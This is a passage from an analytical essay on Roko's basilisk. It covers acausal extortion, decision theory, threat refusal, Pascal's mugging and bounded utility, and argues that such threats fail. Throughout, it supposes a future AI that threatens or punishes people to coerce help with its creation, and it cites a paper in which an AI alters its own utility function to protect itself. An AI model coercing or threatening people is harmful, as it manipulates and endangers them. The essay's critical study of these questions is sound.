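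It is hard to see how a person could make one, because the AI doesn't exist yet and nobody can inspect it or ask its earlier victims. If the builders of a punishing machine published its code before they finished it, readers would be in much the same position as Alice. But that would be an ordinary threat by the builders, who would have to want such a machine.

A common cause behind people's expectations and the AI's behavior wouldn't give the AI a reason to punish either. For example, a society that enjoys stories about punishment might also be more likely to build machines that punish. People's expectations would then be correlated with what the AI does, but the AI couldn't have changed the stories by adopting a different policy. A timeless or updateless agent would have a reason to punish only if people's predictions depended on the same reasoning that determines its own choice.

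### Yudkowsky's objections

In a 2014 Reddit thread, quoted by LessWrong, Yudkowsky gave several reasons why Roko's argument fails. The most obvious is that a future agent gains nothing by carrying out the threat, since punishment can't cause anything in the past. He didn't regard this objection as decisive, because it relies on causal decision theory, and most arguments against the view that rational players always defect in the prisoner's dilemma also count against that theory.

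He also objected that the AI would do better if people believed the threat but the AI never carried it out. Using the figures above and including the full cost, the possible results for the AI are as follows.

| | It punishes | It does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody expects punishment | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Nobody expects punishment | 990 | 1,000 |

Whatever people expect, the AI is better off by 10 if it does not punish. It does best when people fear punishment and it does not carry it out, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting against someone who cooperates. It has a reason to punish only if people can tell a real threat from a bluff.

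Yudkowsky objected that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. Under his theory, players need to know a great deal about each other to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even when both are trying to. He thought two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might manage this, but he saw no reason for a person to make that much effort just to give a blackmailer an incentive to follow through.

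The objections about bluffing and knowledge depend on each other. An AI would prefer to bluff if it could, and it can because people have no way to check. Together, the objections make a strong case that such threats don't work on people today, but this case depends on what people can know, so it doesn't show that the threats are impossible for every kind of agent. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that the threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what will happen once AI exists, when that argument will no longer apply.

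Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles, which he withheld in case the ones he had described were flawed. This is consistent with his views on dangerous information, but readers can give little weight to arguments they haven't seen.

### Thinking in sufficient detail

In an angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky told readers not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail them. Someone who lost sleep after reading about the basilisk could easily conclude that the warning applied to them.

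But he was concerned with the kind of detail Alice has. She has Bob's code, so her expectations would change if his policy did. A reader of the story might spend months imagining the AI's prison and its reasons for using it, but the resulting picture would be just as detailed if the real AI, supposing there ever is one, were going to leave everyone alone. The reader is still responding only to a story, so the AI would still gain nothing by punishing her.

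According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a person would need something like a planet-sized brain to simulate an AI closely enough to make a specific deal with it. One commenter on it had been thinking about such threats for about ten months and feared having gone into too much detail. The commenter described thinking about some characteristics of an AI, a human or an alien "in a kind of general way". Thoughts like these carry no information about what a particular future agent would do.

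Simulation may not be the only way to learn what an agent would do. Raemon quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents could reach agreements with less computation by writing short proofs about each other. This weakens the point about planet-sized brains, since a person can follow a short proof. But any proof about an agent needs premises about that agent. Someone might prove that every AI with a certain design would punish people without knowing whether the AI that people eventually build will have that design. Critch also thinks that distant agents would mostly settle on widely acceptable norms, as moral philosophers try to, and that it is a mistake to focus on a single partner who might treat us badly.

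A future AI would not have a motive to punish someone just because they had heard of the basilisk. Having heard of it could still make them a target if the AI had another reason to punish people who knew, such as a rule its builders gave it.

### Refusing every threat

If someone did know enough to be open to this kind of blackmail, the advice on LessWrong is to commit credibly to never giving in, even when giving in would leave them better off at the time, because a blackmailer has little reason to threaten a person who will refuse.

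*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI that has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who has its source code and can predict its actions perfectly writes a computer virus that would cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it by paying her $100 million. She is cautious, so she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

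Once the blackmailer has released the virus, a causal agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. She can foresee this, so she releases it. An agent that chooses its policy in advance and sticks to it would refuse to pay. If she foresees that refusal, she never releases the virus, and the agent loses nothing.

Her predictions don't have to be perfect for refusal to be the better policy. Suppose she always blackmails agents that would pay, and with probability e mistakenly blackmails one that would refuse. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing costs $150 million × e on average. This is less than the $100 million cost of paying as long as she is wrong about refusers less than two thirds of the time.

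Evidential agents do badly in Soares and Fallenstein's other example. An AI has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there that would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million if she asked. She sends the AI a letter only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would not. The letter explains this rule. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Over all cases, including those in which no letter is sent, an agent that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million and an agent that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million.

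Auerbach was therefore right that how a person makes decisions can affect whether she is worth blackmailing. But he thought followers of timeless decision theory were the ones in danger, whereas the agents who pay in these examples follow causal and evidential decision theory. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that timeless or updateless agents would give in to blackmail.

Someone who hears the basilisk story can't count on the same protection, because the researcher is dealing with one victim, while the AI would apply a single rule to everybody. Suppose 10,000 people know about the threat and can all read the AI's policy. Each person who would give in adds 0.1 to the AI's expected gain, and the AI loses 0.001 for each refuser it punishes. If 1,000 would give in and 9,000 would refuse, the gain is 100 and the loss is 9. One more refusal changes these to 99.9 and 9.001, so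 the AI has almost as much reason to punish as before, and the person who refused is among those it would punish. The loss exceeds the gain only when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 would give in. Refusal works well when it is widespread, but one person who refuses alone gets little protection unless the AI can recognise committed refusers and sees no point in threatening them.

Yudkowsky has described a less absolute rule, though he was writing about commitment races, in which each side tries to be the first to bind itself, and not about Roko's argument. In one example, he and another player can share $10, which he thinks they should split equally, but the other player demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree slightly less than five times in six. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so the demand gains nothing over an equal split. Yudkowsky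 also loses out, expecting only about $3.33.

Commitment races are a problem for any policy of refusal. According to LessWrong, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat, even when doing so is against its interests. If a blackmailer has committed to punishing all refusers and a victim has committed to refusing all blackmailers, both do badly, and it is unclear which should have expected the other to back down.

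No one has a complete theory of how rational agents should handle threats. According to LessWrong, updateless decision theory is not fully formalised, and nobody has solved "the particular problem of defining a blackmail-free equilibrium", meaning a stable state in which nobody gains by blackmailing anyone. Timeless and updateless decision theory both require working out what would have followed if an agent's algorithm had produced a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein found no fully satisfactory way to do this. There is good support for refusing threats as a rule of thumb, but no proof that it is always best. The basilisk argument has the same gap, because nobody has proved that a rational AI would make such threats.

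### Whether such threats work on humans

Raemon thinks that acausal extortion "really just doesn't work on humans", and reports knowing about 100 people who take trade between distant agents seriously without worrying about extortion. This is weak evidence, since those people may have influenced one another. In another LessWrong discussion, *Is acausal extortion possible*, one commenter points out that we don't know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them. The commenter calls any actual case of giving in "merely a testament to the power of human imagination", which fits the case where q1 equals q0.

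The strongest recent defence of the basilisk is a LessWrong post of 26 April 2026 that links to *Worrying less about acausal extortion* and argues that the basilisk may work on humans. Readers voted it down to −8. The post considers any superintelligence that wants to exist, rather than Roko's well-meaning AI.

The post's best argument is a reply to Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. The post agrees that nobody can model a whole superintelligence, but claims that nobody needs to, because most of such a mind would have no bearing on whether it punishes people. According to the post, that decision depends on a short piece of reasoning, which anyone who understood the basilisk story has already followed.

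This would make accurate prediction much easier if the AI decided by that reasoning. The writer considers whether the AI might instead run the reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and ignore the result. The writer replies that, under a theory like Yudkowsky's, a single piece of reasoning settles both what the human expects and what the AI does, so if the AI could ignore the result, the human must have made a mistake. But this assumes the connection that the argument needs to establish. Some people who follow the story conclude that the AI would punish, and others conclude that it would not. They can't all be running the calculation that settles its policy, and nothing in their own thoughts shows which of them are, if any.

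The post also treats the number of people disturbed by the basilisk as a sign that such a policy would benefit an AI, but their fear, too, is only a response to a story. Another suggestion is that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small, random share of possible worlds. That would lower K, but it would also make the threat less frightening, and the AI would still have no reason to punish anyone if it gained nothing by doing so.

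One commenter on the post recommends studying whether acausal blackmail could happen to a computer program. Someone would write an agent that concludes it should give in, then check whether each step of its reasoning was valid. This seems a sensible test, because the programmer would have to put every assumption about what the agent knows into the code.

Other replies came when the same writer asked for strong arguments against acausal extortion. One person answered that people who have done nothing resembling mathematics are nowhere near the required level of knowledge, and that the AI would know this and not bother to punish them. The writer replied that a rough model might be enough. Another commenter said that people choose whether to act on such thoughts, and that acting on them is what creates the incentive. This is roughly true of people as a group, as the example of the 10,000 hearers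 shows, but one person's choice has little effect.

A more technical reply is that an AI that started out as a causal agent would see nothing to gain from honouring the threat. Such an agent may have good reason to rewrite itself so that it can keep bargains with agents who predict it, but only bargains that begin after the rewriting. Soares and Fallenstein reach a similar result with a variant of their virus example, in which the researcher copies the AI's original code before the AI can change itself. The AI could protect itself by resolving never to pay, but a causal agent doesn't do so, because it believes that its decision now can't affect what she predicts from the old code. People imagining the basilisk today are also making their predictions before the AI exists, so by the same reasoning the AI would believe that carrying out the threat couldn't affect what they did.

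The defender answered that an AI might have learned timeless decision theory by the time it became superintelligent. The commenter replied that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it. The basilisk argument therefore needs the further assumption that people build or train an AI that cares how its policy would have influenced people before it existed. Such an AI seems possible, but the defence doesn't show that advanced AIs would tend to become like this.

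The April 2026 post concludes that the question is still open, partly because critics of the basilisk agree that it fails but disagree about why. Their disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The argument requires the AI to exist, to find out who helped, to influence people through its actual policy, and to gain more than it loses. One critic may doubt that people could predict the AI's policy, while another doubts that it would care about the past. Both can be right, and either objection, if correct, would defeat the argument.

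## Rival threats and very small probabilities

Someone who accepts all the earlier objections to the basilisk can still fall back on the size of the harm. On this argument, the threat may be very improbable, but the punishment would be so terrible that a hearer should comply anyway. If complying costs c and lowers the probability of a harm L by p, it is worth the cost when

p × L > c

However small p is, a large enough L will satisfy this condition.

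### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence even if they think it unlikely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* distinguishes three forms of his argument, two of which use expected value. In the simpler of those two, a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists. If not, she loses only something finite, such as time spent in church. If p is her credence that God exists, then

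EU(believing) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞

The expected utility of not believing is finite, so she should believe whenever p is above zero. But an infinite reward makes too many options look equally good. Someone who resolves to believe only if she wins a lottery also has infinite expected utility, because even a one in a million chance of an infinite reward is worth an infinite amount.

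Pascal's mugging involves only finite stakes. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky had in mind a standard way to set prior probabilities, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. But a few symbols are enough to describe 3^^^^3, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

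*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal refuses, sensibly pointing out that a stranger is much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how probable it is that he would use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, which may be a mistake, because he doesn't yet know the size of the promise. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which are worth 100 days in expectation. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

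*Implicit Religion*, an academic journal, published *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which considers how much the basilisk owes to older religious arguments. The resemblance is real, but the basilisk differs from both of Pascal's cases in several ways:

- The probability need not be tiny. As the Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, a mugging requires very small probabilities as well as high stakes. Roko's own figure was 1 in 500. At that level, the argument is an ordinary one about risk, and the thing to dispute is the figure.
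- The AI itself has made no demand, whereas a mugger's words are at least some evidence of what he will do.
- Complying can help to create the danger. Five dollars won't give a mugger magic powers, but a donation might help someone to build the AI, which would put other people at risk.
- The harm usually falls on the hearer, not on a vast number of strangers.

### Leaving out the other threat-makers

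The best-known reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection, that he considered only one God. *Pascal's Mugging* mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes a similar figure, Martin's "perverse master" (1983), who punishes people for betting on him and rewards those who don't. It adds that the objection doesn't need other gods, since a pleasure machine that gave everyone infinite happiness, whatever they believed, would also work.

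The same fault affects the fallback argument for the basilisk. It includes one threat-maker and leaves out those with other target rules, such as one that punishes people who complied. The earlier calculation, in which paying £30 removed an expected loss of £100, omitted this possibility.

In an invented example, a hearer faces a harm of 1,000,000, in whatever units she uses to measure value. If she refuses, the first threat-maker will inflict it with probability 0.000001. If she complies, a rival will inflict it with probability 0.0000009. Complying itself also makes her worse off by 0.5.

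| Threat-makers in the model | Risk if she refuses | Risk if she complies | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she complies, with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first alone | 0.000001 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The first and its rival | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 1 | 1.4 |

With only the first threat-maker in the model, complying prevents an expected loss of 1 but causes a loss of 0.5. When she adds the rival, the expected loss prevented falls to 0.1, which is less than the loss from complying. She should comply only if the rival's probability is below 0.0000005, half the first threat-maker's probability. A threat-maker that harms everyone still makes no difference, because it adds the same expected loss whether or not she complies.

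The rivals' target rules also matter. Suppose there are ten possible threat-makers, at most one of which will exist. Each has a probability of 0.0000001 and would harm anyone who hadn't helped it in particular. If the hearer can help only one, her risk is 0.000001 if she refuses them all and 0.0000009 if she helps one. These are the same figures as before, and complying still isn't worth a loss of 0.5. If the loss were less than 0.1, she should help the most probable of the ten. Rivals like these can never make refusing safer than complying, because each would punish her for refusing too. Only a rival that spares people who refuse, like the perverse master, can do that.

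Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view is that the objection is decisive, though he disputes its ambitious version. The objection works against the basilisk if it brings the expected saving below the cost of complying, even if the threats don't all cancel out. That cost may be high, as Roko's target group had to give up all their disposable income.

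### Whether the rivals are as probable

Defenders of the basilisk reply that its rivals are less probable. They argue that people have a reason to build an AI that punishes those who don't build it, and a reason not to build one that punishes its builders, so the first kind should be more common.

This might be partly true, but people who are frightened enough to build an AI don't have to build one that punishes anyone. They would be safer with one that leaves everybody alone. The rival also has a plausible motive. If an AI caused a disaster, the survivors might want to find the people who had knowingly helped to build it, and might use a later AI to do so. Governments already punish people for helping to make dangerous things much more often than for failing to donate to a project. It isn't obvious which motive is more likely to shape a future AI, and in the example above the first threat-maker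 would have to be more than twice as probable as its rival.

Another version of the reply is that people discuss the basilisk far more often than its rivals, which might be evidence in its favour. Suppose the hearer starts with a probability of 0.000001 for each threat, then applies the likelihood ratio of 1.2 from the earlier example about fame. The basilisk's probability rises to about 0.0000012, and complying would save her an expected 0.2, which is still less than 0.5. She would need a ratio above 1.5, and the basilisk's fame probably doesn't justify one. A story about an AI that punishes its helpers would frighten few people, because most never planned to help, so it would spread less widely than the basilisk even if it were equally likely to come true.

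She may also not know which threat is more probable. Suppose she is 60% confident that the first threat is more probable by 0.0000001, and 40% confident that the rival threat is more probable by the same amount. The expected difference is then 0.00000002, which makes complying worth 0.02.

A mugger who makes his threat in person gives a better reason to break the tie. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* asked why refusing to pay should make deaths more likely rather than less, given that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might equally cause a catastrophe in some other world. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third doubted that this applies to someone who opens with an outrageous claim and stands to profit from it. Even so, the mugger's words are probably stronger evidence that he will carry out the threat than that he will do the reverse.

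Rival threats help less when the stakes are unlimited. If the harm in the first example rises to 10,000,000 and the probabilities stay the same, complying saves an expected 1.0 and is worthwhile again. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) therefore rejects the idea that opposite possibilities solve the mugging. With 3^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference between the probability that a stranger will save them and the probability that he will kill them would outweigh everything else, and we have no reason to expect the two probabilities to match exactly.

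But the probabilities may change. If a harm ten times as great is a tenth as likely from either threat-maker, complying again saves only 0.1. The hearer therefore needs to know whether probability falls as fast as the stakes rise.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why it should, at least when the stakes are other people's lives. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* dates his suggestion to a comment of 21 October 2007, two days after Yudkowsky's post. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only one of them can be the person who decides. Before looking at any evidence about her own position, someone should therefore put the probability that she is the decider at about 1 in N. *Pascal's Muggle* allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility and for each person's fate depending on up to ten decisions, which gives a limit of 100 in N.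 Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty" because it applies to how much influence a person has, not to how many people exist.

Suppose a stranger tells a woman that £5 will save a million lives. Before applying the penalty, she gives him a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the power to save them. These figures are invented.

| Lives he claims to save | Expected lives saved without the penalty | Expected lives saved with the penalty |
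|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.0001 |

The penalty divides her credence by the number of lives, so the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. He could still persuade her with evidence. If he did something that was a million times more likely if he was telling the truth than if he was lying, paying him would save about 100 lives in expectation, whatever number he had claimed. The penalty also doesn't prevent people from believing that they are influential. Yudkowsky estimates a prior of about 1 in 10^68 for the hypothesis that the rest of the reachable universe depends on humans. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks ordinary experience can easily supply.

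The size of the penalty depends on what one counts. If the basilisk threatens only the hearer, counting people gives no penalty, even for a million years of torture, because only one person's fate is at stake. One could instead count centuries of life, a unit Yudkowsky also uses. A million years contain 10,000 centuries, and the hearer makes her decision in only one century, so the penalty is about 10,000. Counting days would make it about 365 million. There is no obvious reason to think any one of these units is the right one.

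If the AI threatens a million strangers, the penalty applies only if the hearer includes those strangers in the group from which she imagines herself drawn. If she counts only people who have received such a demand, the penalty disappears. The same difficulty with reference classes arose in the arguments about copies.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that a large enough penalty seems to rule out learning. In his story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the victim still refuses to believe that the mugger can save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10^100). No evidence that a human brain could take in would overcome a prior of 1 in a googolplex. For the same reason, a physicist would have to reject a simple, well-tested theory if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

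Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the victim can hand over the five dollars while still thinking the mugger is almost certainly lying, because even a tiny credence matters when it is multiplied by so many lives. If the torn sky is evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion to one, paying saves about a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. He would rather treat such a sight as a sign that he had set the prior wrongly, and reconsider it.

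The leverage penalty also doesn't stop every mugging. If the mugger has exactly a 1 in N chance of telling the truth, paying five dollars to save N lives saves one life on average, so paying is still worthwhile. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses.

Another objection is that a bystander who overhears the mugger has no power over anybody's fate, so he could apparently believe the offer when the victim, with the same evidence, could not. This objection seems answerable. If N people depend on one decision, standing next to the person who makes it is almost as rare as being that person, so the bystander should apply nearly the same penalty.

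A more general objection is that people should not lower a probability just because it leads to an awkward decision. Hanson's argument partly answers this, since it rests on how rare influential positions must be. But it doesn't apply to a harm that falls on the hearer alone unless she starts counting centuries or days, and she would need a separate reason to do that.

### Bounded utility

The responses so far all reduce the probability of the threat or weigh it against rival threats. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging designed to work despite such responses. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on claims of magic. Disbelieving him doesn't help much here, so one might instead change the rule for how a person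 should decide.

One such change is to limit utility. If no outcome can be worse than −100,000, a risk of 0.000001 can never justify giving up more than 0.1 units of utility to avoid it, however many years of torture the storyteller adds. According to one commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from consistent preferences, does not determine whether that function has a limit. A person can therefore have limited utility and still have consistent preferences.

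It is hard to decide where to set the limit. Another commenter objects that any limit is arbitrary, and that the mugging would still work if the limit were high enough. With a limit of 1 billion, a 0.000001 probability of the maximum loss could justify accepting a loss of up to 1,000 to avoid it.

A limit also makes a person nearly indifferent to further harm once things are bad enough. Suppose she measures the badness of n deaths as

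1,000,000 × n / (n + 1,000,000)

This treats small numbers of deaths almost proportionally and never exceeds 1,000,000. A billion deaths would count as about 999,000 and two billion as about 999,500, so the second billion would matter to her only about as much as the first 500 deaths. A limit on how bad one's own life can be seems easier to defend, since people may well care less about each extra year of an already terrible punishment. The basilisk usually threatens only the hearer, so a limit of that kind is enough to answer it.

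Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might change its own utility function to protect itself. Their example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone threatened to remove all paperclips from an infinite universe, a credence of 1 in a trillion that the threat was real could be enough to make the AI pay. The AI might therefore prefer to stop caring about such threats, although it would then also ignore a real one.

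### Ignoring very small probabilities

Instead of limiting utility, a person could treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to give a principled reason for doing this, but acknowledges that its method of choosing the threshold is still a little arbitrary. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000, the hearer could dismiss both threat-makers in the example without comparing them. The rule would not help someone who accepts Roko's estimate of 1 in 500, which is well above that threshold.

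Ignoring very small probabilities works worst when small risks add up. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of a pilot who skips one check and will almost certainly land safely. Suppose that the check lowers the chance of a crash by 1 in 10 million, and that pilots ignore any probability below 1 in a million. They would all skip the check, which would cause about two extra crashes over 20 million flights. An airline that considered all the flights together would require the check, so the rule's result depends on whether it is applied to one flight or to many.

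One can also split a risk above the threshold into more detailed possibilities that each fall below it. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a cellar will flood is above a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so it counts. If we divide it into 100 equally likely floods, each on a different group of dates, each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and none of them counts. The basilisk raises the same problem, since a hearer could ignore each detailed version of the threat while taking seriously the general possibility that a future AI will harm her. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a way to decide how finely to divide the possibilities.

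Philosophers have found that any rule for such choices has unwelcome consequences. Suppose someone is certain to get one extra year of happy life. She can trade this for a 99% chance of ten years, which looks like a good trade. She can then keep trading, and each trade multiplies the reward by ten and its probability by 0.99. After 1,375 trades, she has slightly less than a 1 in a million chance of 10^1375 years.

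If she maximises expected utility and values every extra year equally, she accepts every trade. Some philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on a remote chance "fanaticism", and others accept it because they think the alternatives are worse. To avoid it, she must refuse at least one trade, or accept them all and still prefer the certain year she began with. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, she would refuse the trade that took the probability below it, even though that trade lowered the probability by only 1% and multiplied the reward by ten. With bounded utility, she would stop trading once the reward's utility was so close to its limit that multiplying the reward by ten added almost none.

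Even a fanatic has no obvious reason to obey the basilisk. She would have to compare its threat with every other improbable way of gaining or losing something enormous. If she cares about the people who might live in the future, and the money the basilisk demands could instead slightly reduce the risk of human extinction, spending it that way might well have a much higher expected value.
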